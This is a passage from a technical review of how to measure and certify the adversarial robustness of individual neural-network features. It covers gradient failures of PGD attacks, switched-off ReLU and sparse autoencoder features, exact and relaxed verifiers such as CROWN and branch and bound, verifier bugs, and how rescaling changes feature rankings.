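Gradients can also be too small to follow. When a network is very confident, its cross-entropy loss is close to zero, and rounding errors can swamp the gradient. Lee and Chandrakasan found this in networks that were not designed to resist attacks. They got around it by aiming the attack at the second most likely class, which makes the loss large again. For one CIFAR-10 network with batch normalization, this lowered accuracy under PGD from 6.26% to 0.10%. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) analyses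 the numerical errors behind the problem. An attack on the feature itself avoids the problem because it does not use the cross-entropy loss.

Pintor and colleagues proposed an automatic check for each of six failures. The checks were made for classifiers, but they carry over to single features:

| Failure | Warning sign for a classifier | Equivalent for one feature |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or can't be computed | The same, for the feature's gradient |
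| Noisy gradient | The loss changes by 10% or more under tiny random changes | The feature's value does |
| Lost success | The last point is harmless, but an earlier one was adversarial | An earlier point moved the feature further |
| Stopped too early | The best loss is still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | The feature's most extreme value is |
| Wrong target | The attack fools a substitute model but not the real one | The attack changes the loss but hardly moves the feature |
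| Stuck search | The attack fails even without a budget | Without a budget, the feature stays below values it reaches on real images |

The last check is especially useful for features. If some photograph in the dataset gives a unit the value 5, an attack without a budget could turn any other image into that photograph, so it should reach at least 5. If it doesn't, the search is faulty, and a small shift within the budget is little evidence that the feature is robust. Pintor and colleagues stress that even passing all six checks doesn't prove robustness, because a stronger attack may still exist.

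### A ReLU unit that is switched off

One failure is particularly important for single features. A ReLU unit computes a *pre-activation* $u$ and outputs $\max(0, u)$. Suppose $u = -0.05$ on some image and allowed changes to the image can raise or lower $u$ by up to 0.35. The unit outputs 0 on this image, and the worst change raises its output to 0.3.

PGD applied to the output won't find this change. The output stays at zero while $u$ is slightly negative, so its gradient with respect to every pixel is zero. PGD therefore stays at its starting point and returns a shift of 0.

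Random restarts rarely help. Suppose that $u$ is linear in the 3,072 numbers of a small colour image, with weights of equal size, and that the budget is $\ell_\infty$. The worst change raises $u$ by 0.35 because the changes to all the pixel values raise $u$ together. In a random change, most of these effects cancel, and $u$ typically moves by only $0.35/\sqrt{3 \times 3072}$, or about 0.004. The unit becomes active only if $u$ rises by more than 0.05, which is about 14 times as much.

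Attacking $u$ instead of the output avoids this problem. The gradient of $u$ is not zero, so PGD can raise $u$ from $-0.05$ to 0.3, which raises the output from 0 to 0.3. Unlike the cross-entropy loss, $u$ is a safe substitute, because $\max(0,u)$ never falls when $u$ rises. The change that gives the highest $u$ therefore also gives the highest output.

This does not fix the ReLU units in earlier layers, which can also be off and block part of the gradient. In one network, Lee and Chandrakasan found that a one-step attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 switched 7.73% of the ReLU units on or off. When they computed gradients with a smooth function in place of ReLU, accuracy under attack usually fell by only about one percentage point, but in one case accuracy under a one-step attack fell by 10 points. People who generate images that excite a chosen unit use a similar method. For the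 first 16 steps, the Python library visual can replace every ReLU with a version that has a different gradient.

The error is larger for units that are rarely active. Suppose two units each output either 0 or 1, and allowed changes can shift each by 0.3 on every image. Unit A is active on 60% of images and unit B on 5%. An attack on the output finds the full shift when the unit is active and no shift when it is inactive.

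| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images on which it is active | 60% | 5% |
| True average shift | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Measured average shift | 0.18 | 0.015 |
| Standard deviation on clean images | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| True standardized shift | 0.61 | 1.38 |
| Measured standardized shift | 0.37 | 0.07 |

B is more than twice as fragile as A, but the attack makes B look five times as robust as A. Using more images would not help, because the attack fails on every image where the unit is off.

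For robust usefulness, the error mostly affects one class. Suppose a unit tends to be active when $y=+1$. The harmful change for that class lowers the unit's output. If the unit is already off, its output can't go lower, so a shift of zero is correct. For $y=-1$, the harmful change switches the unit on, which the attack misses.

Many image networks reduce this problem by averaging. In a ResNet-50, each penultimate unit is the average of a ReLU channel over 49 positions in the image, and its gradient is exactly zero only if the channel is off at all of them. If each position were active 5% of the time, independently of the others, the gradient would be zero on about 8% of images, compared with 95% for a single position. Neighbouring positions tend to be on or off together, so the true share is probably higher. Even when a few positions are active, the gradient reflects only those, and the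 attack may miss changes that would switch on the rest.

### Sparse autoencoder features

The problem is harder to avoid in a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that rewrites a representation as a few active features from a large dictionary. Researchers use SAEs to find interpretable features in language models. On any input, almost all of these features are off, like unit B.

Some SAEs also apply a threshold. *JumpReLU*, used in *Jumping Ahead* (2024) and described in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), outputs zero if a feature's pre-activation is below a learned threshold and otherwise outputs the pre-activation unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5 and a pre-activation of 0.45, the feature's output and gradient are both zero. If a change to the input raises the pre-activation by 0.06, the output jumps to 0.51. A gradient-based attack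 on the output would therefore miss a large shift that a small input change can cause.

Attacking the pre-activation works here too, because a higher pre-activation never gives a lower output. Attacking the pre-activation alone is not enough for a *TopK* SAE, which keeps only the $k$ largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. A feature can then switch off because other features' pre-activations rise above its own, even if its own hasn't changed.

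Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs of both types on three language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They tried to switch selected features on or off by changing only one token (a word or part of a word). Their search used the values before the threshold, so it avoided the zero gradient. They succeeded with more than 60% of the selected features, and with about 90% when trying to switch features off. When they asked another language model to replace one word with a synonym, none of the selected features switched, although the set of most active features changed by roughly 30%.

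These percentages are lower bounds, and Li and colleagues say that more computing power would probably make the attacks stronger. The percentages also don't describe a typical feature. For each text, the tests covered five features, chosen either because they were the most or least active or because they behaved differently on a second, unrelated text. For features chosen the second way, at least one text is known to put the feature in the desired state.

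The attacks consistently failed to activate the features with the lowest activation. Li and colleagues think that most of these are "dead" features, which no input activates. That is plausible, but a failed attack can't confirm it. Some of the features may be active on other texts but too far below their threshold here for one token to activate them. A better search might have activated others. Running the SAE on a large collection of text would at least identify the ones that are not dead.

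### How large the error has been

To measure an attack's error, we need to compare its result with the exact answer. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) computed the exact answer for several small ReLU networks. They wrote each network as a set of linear constraints, with a yes-or-no variable for every ReLU that an allowed change could switch on or off. A solver then either found an allowed change that fools the network or proved that none exists.

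They compared the results with PGD on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, with $\ell_\infty$ budgets. The four MNIST networks below have the same design, but each was trained for its own budget. Some CIFAR-10 results are ranges because the solver ran out of time on some images. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of correctly classified but vulnerable images on which PGD found no mistake.

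| Dataset and budget | Error on clean images | Error under PGD | Exact worst-case error | Vulnerable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 39.14% | 48.23% | 49.84–50.20% | 15–18% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 18–23% |

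PGD was off by 0.27 percentage points at the smallest MNIST budget and by almost 10 at the largest. It mostly missed images for which the smallest damaging change barely fits within the budget. Tjeng and colleagues suggest that few starting points lead to an adversarial example for such images.

Attacks have improved since 2017. Lee and Chandrakasan ran PGD with five random starts on four networks of this kind, then added their repairs for near-zero loss and ReLU gradients. For an MNIST network with a budget of 0.4, the repairs lowered measured accuracy from 54.96% to 54.09%, still above the exact figure of 52.40%. Across the four networks, the repairs closed between 30% and 58% of the gap between PGD's measured accuracy and the exact accuracy.

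All these figures count right and wrong predictions, so an attack that almost changes a prediction counts as a complete miss. A feature's shift is a real number, so an attack that reaches 95% of the maximum is only 5% off. *Training Safe Neural Networks with Global SDP Bounds* (2024) compared PGD's result with the exact maximum of a network's single real-valued output and found the two very close for small networks. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) reports a strong linear correlation between the distance at which attacks fool a network and the exact distance. A well-run attack on an ordinary feature may therefore come close to the true value. But nobody designed these networks to hide damaging changes from attacks, and the comparisons don't cover rarely active units, where the search can fail completely.

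### Why the order of features can change

An attack that understated every feature's shift by the same amount would still rank the features correctly, even though the scores would be wrong. An attack reverses the order of two features, as happened with units A and B, when its error on the more fragile one exceeds its error on the other by more than the true difference between their shifts.

Lee and Chandrakasan found such a reversal among whole networks. They trained one type of network on CIFAR-10 with different *regularizers*, which are training penalties or constraints meant to improve generalization or robustness. They then measured accuracy under a one-step attack with a budget of 4/255, before and after repairing the attack's gradients.

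| Regularizer | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the repaired attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization (limits how much each layer can stretch its input) | 31.50% | 9.86% |
| Weight decay | 31.47% | 20.31% |
| Orthonormal penalty (keeps the rows of weight matrices at right angles) | 27.19% | 13.25% |
| Input gradient penalty (keeps the loss from changing steeply with the input) | 24.93% | 23.18% |

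The repair moved spectral normalization from first place to last and the input gradient penalty from last to first. PGD, a stronger attack, already gave the correct order for this pair before the repair, with the input gradient penalty at 12.80% and spectral normalization at 7.50%.

A ranking of features is therefore more credible if it stays the same when the attack gets more steps, more restarts or a different objective. This is only a partial test, because all the attacks may share a weakness. For example, a hundred restarts of an attack on the output of unit B would all give the same wrong score.

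### Sampling and selection

Robust usefulness is an average over all inputs, but researchers estimate it from a sample. Pintor and colleagues used 100 images per test, and Scionis and colleagues used 1,000. For a feature with variance one, the standard error is roughly 0.1 with 100 images and roughly 0.03 with 1,000, and the estimate can be too high or too low. The inequality at the start of this section holds exactly for the sampled images, but a score of $-0.05$ from 100 images does not establish that the feature is non-robust over all inputs.

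Choosing the feature with the most extreme score adds a bias. Suppose a layer has 512 features, all with a true robust usefulness of 0.3, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest score will then be about 0.6 and the lowest about 0, even though the features are equally robust. In practice, researchers score all features on the same images, so the errors are correlated and the spread is usually smaller.

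Researchers can remove this bias by choosing the feature on one set of images and reporting its score on another, but the attack's error also influences the choice, and new images don't remove that error. The feature with the highest measured robustness is likely to be one on which the attack worked badly, and the attack will probably work just as badly on new images. The chosen feature therefore needs to be tested on new images with a different attack, preferably one aimed at its pre-activation.

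For the feature that looks most fragile, selection makes the score too low, while a weak attack makes it too high. If the score is still clearly below zero on new images, the feature is very likely non-robust, however weak the attack was.

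## Can verification bound a feature's robustness from below?

A *verifier* is a program that computes limits on a network's values instead of searching for a damaging input. For a feature $f$ and an input $x$, it returns two certified bounds, $L(x)$ and $U(x)$, such that

$$L(x)\;\le\; f(x+\delta)\;\le\; U(x)\qquad\text{for every allowed } \delta.$$

No allowed change can push the feature past the bounds, though they may be too loose for the feature ever to come near them. A correct verifier can therefore underestimate a feature's robustness but, unlike an attack, can't overestimate it.

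Researchers mostly use verifiers on a classifier's output. To bound an internal unit's activation, we can cut the network off after that unit and treat the activation as the output. Many tools only check whether a given limit holds, for example whether the activation always stays above 0.5, so finding a good value for $L(x)$ takes several runs with different limits.

The method of Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake computes bounds that equal the true extremes, but it is too slow for most networks. Faster verifiers compute looser bounds.

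### Interval propagation

The simplest verifier gives every number in the network a range and updates the ranges layer by layer. If a layer computes $Wx+b$ and each coordinate $x_j$ lies within $r_j$ of a centre $c_j$, then the outputs lie within $|W|r$ of $Wc+b$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU turns the range $[l,u]$ into $[\max(0,l),\max(0,u)]$. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

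Interval propagation uses no gradients, so it works on the switched-off ReLU unit where PGD got stuck. It maps the unit's pre-activation range of $[-0.4, 0.3]$ to $[0, 0.3]$, which gives the true shift of 0.3.

It does worse when a feature combines several units. Take the input $x=(1,0)$ with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1, and two units

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2).$$

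Both pre-activations stay between 0.8 and 1.2, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. The unit $h_1$ is 1 on the clean input and can shift by at most 0.2, which is also the bound that interval propagation gives. The feature $h_1-h_2$ equals $2x_2$, so it can also shift by at most 0.2. But interval propagation uses only each unit's range, $[0.8,1.2]$, and subtracting one range from the other gives $[-0.4,0.4]$, a shift of up to 0.4. The feature can't reach 0.4, because $h_1$ would have to be 1.2, which requires $x_1=1.1$, while $h_2$ was 0.8, which requires $x_1=0.9$.

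The certificate makes $h_1$ look twice as robust as $h_1-h_2$, although they are equally robust. This happens because $x_1$ reaches $h_1-h_2$ along two paths and interval propagation treats the paths as independent. A direction that mixes many units has many such paths, so this method tends to favour single units over directions.

Each layer of a deep network loosens the ranges it receives. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) bounded the outputs of a tiny two-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models. With a budget of 0.01, the output ranges averaged 63.8 wide under interval propagation and 0.49 under the paper's own method.

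### Linear relaxation

The slack in $h_1-h_2$ disappears if the verifier keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. *Linear relaxation* does this by bounding the feature with linear functions of the input instead of constants. CROWN is the best-known method of this kind. Suppose that $f(x)\ge Ax+c$ for every input $x$ within the budget around $x_0$. Writing such an input as $x_0+\delta$ gives

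$$f(x_0+\delta)\;\ge\; Ax_0+c+A\delta\;\ge\; Ax_0+c-\epsilon\|A\|_*.$$

The last step uses the dual norm, as Goh's formula for linear features does. An upper bound has the same form, with its own $A$ and $c$ and a plus sign before $\epsilon$.

To find $A$ and $c$, the verifier starts at the feature and works backwards. It can substitute the formula for an affine layer exactly. For a ReLU, it needs a range $[l,u]$ for the pre-activation $z$, which it gets by applying the same procedure to the earlier layers. If $l\ge0$, the ReLU passes $z$ on, and if $u\le0$, it outputs zero, so neither case adds slack. If the range includes both signs, the verifier encloses the ReLU between two lines:

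$$\alpha z\;\le\;\max(0,z)\;\le\;\frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

Every $\alpha$ in this range gives a valid bound, so the verifier can adjust it to get the tightest one.

At $x=(1,0)$, both ReLUs stay active under every allowed perturbation. Working backwards from $h_1-h_2$ gives $(x_1+x_2)-(x_1-x_2)=2x_2$, so $A=(0,2)$ and $c=0$. The dual norm of $A$ is 2, so the lower bound is $0-0.1\times2=-0.2$, which is exact.

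At the input $(0,0)$, the feature $h_1+h_2$ is 0. Both pre-activations can range from $-0.2$ to $0.2$, so the upper line for each ReLU is $0.5z+0.1$. Adding the two lines gives an upper bound of $x_1+0.2$, which is at most 0.3, while interval propagation gives 0.4. The true maximum is 0.2, because the sum is $2x_1$ when both units are active and at most 0.2 when only one is.

### Branch and bound

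A verifier can remove the remaining slack by splitting the problem into cases. In the last example, it first splits by the sign of $x_1+x_2$. When $x_1+x_2$ is negative, $h_1$ is off and $h_2$ is at most 0.2. Otherwise $h_1$ equals $x_1+x_2$, but the bound on $h_1+h_2$ is still 0.3, so the verifier splits this case again by the sign of $x_1-x_2$. If $x_1-x_2$ is negative, only $h_1$ is active, and $h_1+h_2$ is at most 0.2. If not, $h_1+h_2$ equals $2x_1$, which is also at most 0.2. The largest bound over all cases is 0.2, which is the exact answer.

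| Feature | Input | True shift | Intervals | Linear relaxation | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | (1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| $h_1-h_2$ | (1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| $h_1+h_2$ | (0, 0) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

This procedure is called *branch and bound*. With $n$ ReLUs of uncertain sign, it can produce up to $2^n$ cases, but a verifier can drop any case whose bound is already good enough. It can also stop at any time and report the weakest bound among the open cases, which is still valid. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch and bound, won the field's yearly contest in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

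### From bounds on single images to a score

Robust usefulness averages the lowest value of $y f(x+\delta)$ over inputs. When $y=+1$, this lowest value is at least $L(x)$. When $y=-1$, it is at least $-U(x)$, because the harmful changes are those that raise the feature. Averaging these limits over a set of images gives a certified lower bound on the feature's robust usefulness on those images, and the attack inequality gives an upper bound:

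$$\text{average certified limit}\;\le\;\text{robust usefulness}\;\le\;\text{average under attack}.$$

Suppose we evaluate a standardized feature $f$ on two images. On the first, with $y=+1$, the certified range is $[0.5,1.2]$, and the best attack lowers the feature to 0.6. On the second, with $y=-1$, the certified range is $[-0.9,-0.1]$, and the best attack raises the feature to $-0.3$. The certified lower bounds on $yf$ are 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.3. The attacked values of $yf$ are 0.6 and 0.3, which average 0.45. So the robust usefulness on these two images lies between 0.3 and 0.45. Certification does not remove the sampling error in estimating robust usefulness for all images.

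If the verifier runs out of time on an image, we have to keep that image and use whatever bound it has proved by then. Fragile features tend to be hard to verify, so leaving out the unfinished images would raise the average, which would then no longer be a lower bound.

Verification can bound a classifier's accuracy from above and below in the same way. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved a CIFAR-10 convolutional network robust on 66.04% of the 10,000 test images at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255. The verifier reached its 1,000-second limit on another 658 images. The network's accuracy under the worst allowed changes is therefore between 66.04% and 72.62%.

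Suppose this procedure gives features A, B and C the intervals $[0.1,0.5]$, $[0.3,0.4]$ and $[0.55,0.6]$. All three are robust, because their lower bounds are above zero. C has the highest robust usefulness, because its lower bound is above the upper bounds of A and B. The intervals don't determine the order of A and B, since A's true score could be 0.15, below B's entire interval, or 0.45, above it. Ranking by attacks alone would put A first, at 0.5 against 0.4, but ranking by certificates alone would put B first, at 0.3 against 0.1.

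To settle whether A or B is more robust, it makes sense to work on A, which has the wider interval. B is more robust if a better attack lowers A's upper end below 0.3, and A is more robust if a tighter certificate raises A's lower end above 0.4.

This rule would also have prevented the mistake about $h_1$ and $h_1-h_2$. An attack easily finds a shift of 0.2 for both. Together with the interval certificates, this means the largest shift is exactly 0.2 for $h_1$ and between 0.2 and 0.4 for $h_1-h_2$, so the two largest shifts may be equal.

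The enclosure also helps catch errors. If a certified lower bound exceeds the value an attack reached on the same images, one of the two computations is wrong.

### Attention heads

At each position in a text, an *attention head* in a language model computes a score for each position it can draw on and takes information mainly from the highest-scoring one. The difference between two scores is one number computed from the input, so it fits the definition of a feature. If the highest score remains the highest under every allowed change, the head keeps attending mainly to the same position.

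Zhang, Huang and colleagues bounded these differences for every head in a layer. Their allowed changes move each coordinate of each token's embedding (the vector that represents the token inside the model) by up to $\epsilon$. In the simplest case, a first-layer score multiplies two vectors that both depend linearly on the embeddings, so the difference between scores is quadratic. If we write the change as $\epsilon\alpha$, with every $\alpha_k$ between $-1$ and $1$, and call the coefficients of the quadratic $c$, $a$ and $H$, then

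$$c+a^\top\alpha+\alpha^\top H\alpha\;\le\; c+\|a\|_1+\sum_k\max(0,H_{kk})+2\sum_{k<l}|H_{kl}|.$$

The first two terms on the right are the linear formula for an $\ell_\infty$ budget, and the others bound the quadratic terms one at a time. GPT-2 normalizes the embeddings before it computes the scores, which adds one more term.

The table shows how often the highest-scoring position provably stayed the same, and how often it survived random sampling combined with PGD. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, GPT-2 medium has 355 million, and BERT-tiny, a text classifier, has 4.4 million.

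| Model and layer | Budget | Certified | Survived sampling and attack | Linear relaxation | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, second layer | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 51.2% | 3.8% |
| GPT-2, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 0.2% | 26.9% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.001 | 13.5% | 83.1% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

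Linear relaxation gave looser bounds than intervals on GPT-2, the reverse of what happened with $h_1-h_2$. Each score is a sum of 64 products, and CROWN bounds every product separately, so the errors add up. The interval method first combines the products into one quadratic form, in which many terms cancel. A more advanced method doesn't always give a tighter bound, so a verifier can run both and keep the better result.

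The figures for GPT-2 medium come from only three texts, each taking about 45 minutes. A larger problem is that the second-layer figures are not proven. To get past the first layer, Zhang, Huang and colleagues replaced it with a linear approximation and added a remainder for the approximation error. A valid remainder requires the largest change in the gradient over all allowed inputs, which they couldn't compute tightly. Instead, they sampled 30 inputs, took the largest change among them and added a safety margin. Sampling, like an attack, can miss the true maximum, so the 41.1% is an estimate of what a certificate would show. The comparison of scores for the first layer needs no sampling.

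The safety margin failed at a factor of 1.5, when the method certified two of GPT-2's next-token predictions that PGD then changed. Zhang, Huang and colleagues raised the factor to 2, which cut the share of predictions certified at a budget of 0.002 from 54% to 40%. They found no further contradictions in 450 checks, but this is weaker evidence than a fresh test because they had chosen the factor to remove the contradictions.

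They also argue that the sampled remainder is safe because a fully proved one always exists and is much larger. On a small four-layer model, the sampled remainder was at most 1.33% of the proved one. The sampled remainder may still be too small, since a value far below a valid upper limit may also be below the true maximum. Few certificates would probably still hold with the proved remainder, which was at least 75 times as large.

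Some of their other results fail the check for errors described above. They also tested whether a head keeps at least a fifth of its attention on the position it attended to most before the change. In GPT-2's first layer with a budget of 0.005, they report that 85.4% of 480 cases received certificates but only 44.8% survived the attack. If both rates refer to the same cases, at least 195 have both a certificate and a counterexample. Either the rates measure different things or one of the computations is wrong.

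Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested two first-layer heads in GPT-2 that earlier research had given the same role, attending to a repeated word. They used 60 sentences with a repeated name. At a budget of 0.0005, they certified that head 10 keeps attending to the same position in all 60 sentences, but could certify this for head 1 in only one. They call this a robustness gap of 98 percentage points. However, the gap compares two lower bounds, and head 1 might be robust but hard to certify. For the first layer as a whole, the method's results were within a few points of the attack's, so the two heads probably do differ greatly in robustness, but only an attack on head 1 could confirm it.

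All these budgets are small. In BERT-tiny, the two closest token embeddings are 0.030 apart, 15 times the largest budget in the table, so the certificates for that model don't cover even a single replaced word.

### Sparse autoencoder features

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied how many of an SAE's 20 most active features stay in the top 20 when the text is paraphrased. They paraphrased text by replacing one word with a synonym, replacing all the content words before a chosen word, or having a language model rewrite the sentence.

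Once we have a set of possible activations, bounding a single SAE feature is easy, because its pre-activation is a weighted sum of the activations in one layer. If each activation $j$ can vary by $r_j$ around its centre, a pre-activation with weights $w_j$ can vary by exactly $\sum_j |w_j| r_j$ around its own. Interval propagation is therefore exact for this step, and a verifier can compute the ranges of all 24,576 features of the GPT-2 SAE with a few matrix operations.

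Finding the set of possible activations is the hard part. Ladner and Althoff ran the paraphrases of each sentence through the model, recorded the activations at the chosen word in each layer, and took the smallest box that contains them. They did not propagate a set of inputs through the earlier layers, because the bounds become too loose. The box certainly includes combinations of activations that no sentence causes, and it may leave out activations that other paraphrases would cause. The certificate holds for every point in the box, but it may not hold for paraphrases whose activations fall outside it.

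This limits their attacks too. In one example, they replaced "someone" with "somebody" in a request about how to "culture a sample". They then ran PGD inside a box of activations from Gemma 2 2B, a 2.6-billion-parameter language model, and found a point where all four biology-related features had dropped out of the top eight. But that point need not be the activation of any real sentence, so the example doesn't show that swapping the two words has this effect.

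To certify that a feature stays in the top 20, Ladner and Althoff count the other features that could reach its lowest possible value. If there are fewer than 20, the feature is certified. In layer 6 of GPT-2, only two or three of the top 20 features passed this test, even after further training to make the SAE easier to verify.

This doesn't show that the other 17 or 18 features are fragile, because the test lets every rival reach its maximum at the same time, and there may be no single point in the box where they all do. Attacks roughly indicate the upper end of the range. With single-synonym boxes, PGD left an average overlap of 0.37 across the layers of the original GPT-2 SAEs, or about 11 of the 20 features. Overlap here is the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in at least one list. The two figures come from different layers and SAE versions, so they don't form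 a proper interval, but the gap between certificate and attack is clearly wide.

A change in the top features isn't always due to a flaw in the SAE, either. GPT-2's own next-word prediction changed for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases.

The results are much better for features that are off. In layer 6 of GPT-2, 74 features were active on an average sentence, and about 8,400 were active somewhere in the box. The remaining two thirds of the dictionary provably stay off throughout the box, so their worst-case shift is zero. Attacks on the output are also least informative for these features.

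This advantage disappears quickly in a TopK SAE for Llama 3.2 1B, which keeps 32 of its 131,072 features. In layer 1, with single-synonym boxes, the verifier could determine whether a feature would be among those 32 for about 96% of the dictionary, leaving 5,336 features undecided. When a language model rewrote the sentence, the number of undecided features rose to 131,037, or all but 35.

Further training can make an SAE easier to certify. Ladner and Althoff penalized the size of the certified error range during this training, which reduced the certified limit on the SAE's reconstruction error by about 90%. The number of features active on an average sentence also fell from 74 to 14. But the training changes the dictionary, so a certificate for a feature in the new SAE doesn't apply to the old feature with the same number, which may respond to different texts.

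### Bugs and rounding errors

A bug in a verifier can make its proofs wrong. To test verifiers, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 small networks to make mistakes at inputs chosen in advance and to be as robust as possible elsewhere. They kept 206 of these counterexamples, which neither PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps nor AutoAttack could find. Any verifier that declares one of these cases robust must have a bug.

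Three well-known verifiers have produced false proofs in tests. In at least one of their two modes, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT wrongly verified all ten cases on two networks with average pooling. The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly verified 29 of 30 cases on three other networks. The tests found no false proofs for ordinary convolutional and fully connected ReLU networks, the kinds these tools have been used on most.

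α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both used a software library that assumed that pooling windows never overlap, and it gave wrong bounds without a warning when they did. The developers have since fixed it. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown.

The word "verified" also means different things in different tools. SobolBox, an entrant in VNN-COMP 2026, can report that a property holds after estimating the network's output range by sampling and optimization, a method its developer describes as unsound. Two other entrants include a method with only probabilistic guarantees. The contest deducts 150 points for each false answer and awards 10 for each correct one, and it now includes cases with hidden counterexamples.

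Rounding is another difficulty, because proofs usually assume exact arithmetic while networks run on rounded numbers. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that broke a constraint slightly, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output misses its constraints by no more than $10^{-4}$, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof.

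Rounding errors of this size hardly matter for robustness scores such as 0.5 and 0.55, but they can matter for an SAE feature whose output jumps at a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the verifier proves that the pre-activation never exceeds 0.49999, a rounding error of 0.0001 could raise the output from zero to 0.5. Such a feature is safely off only if its certified upper bound is below the threshold by more than the possible rounding error.

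Ladner and Althoff used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to check the mathematical steps they added to their verifier. This rules out mistakes in those steps, but not in the code that runs them or in its rounding.

### Which features are within reach

The networks in VNN-COMP 2026 give an idea of the sizes that researchers now try to verify, though a network's inclusion doesn't mean that a tool solved its verification problem.

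| Networks | Parameters | Numbers in the input that can change | Average time limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes |
| Vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| ResNets for CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 17 minutes |
| VGG-16 for ImageNet | 138 million | From a single pixel to all 150,528 | 20 minutes |

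The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The image generators are large, but only five inputs can change, so a verifier can divide the input space itself into small pieces. The vision transformers are tiny compared with GPT-2, yet their designers still kept them shallow and replaced a normalization step to make them easier to verify.

Training also matters. The CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 66.04% comes from a benchmark of networks trained for certification. It classifies 83.54% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.3% for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Ilyas and colleagues. The 658 images on which the verifier ran out of time took more than a week of computing in total.

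Bounding a single feature requires analyzing only the part of the network that computes it. A unit in the third layer of a very large image network may be no harder to bound than the output of a three-layer network. A unit in the penultimate layer is almost as hard to bound as the whole classifier, and that layer has hundreds of units. Even at one second per bound, 512 units and 1,000 images would take about six days.

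It therefore makes sense to run attacks first. If an attack brings a feature's robust usefulness clearly below zero, no certificate can show that the feature is robustly useful. For the remaining features, linear relaxation can bound a whole layer at once, and branch and bound is worth the computation only where the resulting intervals still include zero or overlap with those of a competing feature.

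With this procedure, certificates should be informative today for units in small convolutional or fully connected ReLU networks with budgets around 2/255, particularly if the networks were trained for certification, and for units in the first few layers of larger ones. In language models, the sound results cover comparisons of attention scores in the first layer, under changes much smaller than those a new word would cause. For deeper SAE features, they cover a box of activations. To connect such boxes to the text, Ladner and Althoff propose verifying each block of the model separately and showing that its outputs fall inside the box for the next block. In layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are about five times too small for this.

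## How do activation scale and normalization change the ranking?

Even a perfect verifier reports a unit's worst-case shift on that unit's own scale. A shift of 2 is large for an activation that varies between 0 and 1 but negligible for one that varies between 0 and 1,000. In a ReLU network, the same unit can be rescaled to have either range without changing the network's outputs.

### The rescaling symmetry

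Take a hidden ReLU unit with incoming weights $u$ and bias $b$, and let $h$ be the activations of the layer below. The unit outputs $f=\max(0,\,u^\top h+b)$ and contributes $v_k f$ to unit $k$ of the next layer. Multiply $u$ and $b$ by a number $c>0$. Since $c$ is positive, it doesn't change the sign of the pre-activation, so the new output is

$$\max\big(0,\;c\,(u^\top h+b)\big)=c\,f.$$

Now divide every outgoing weight by $c$. The contribution to unit $k$ is $(v_k/c)(c f)=v_k f$, exactly as before. The next layer receives the same numbers for every input, so the network computes the same function. The unit's shift, however, has grown by $c$, because

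$$|c f(x+\delta)-c f(x)|=c\,|f(x+\delta)-f(x)|$$

for every allowed change $\delta$, including the worst one.

Each hidden unit can have its own scale factor. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) calls the set of all resulting networks a "scale orbit". For any ranking of the units with nonzero raw shifts, the orbit contains a network that produces it. Better attacks and tighter certificates don't help, since their results for each unit are multiplied by that unit's factor.

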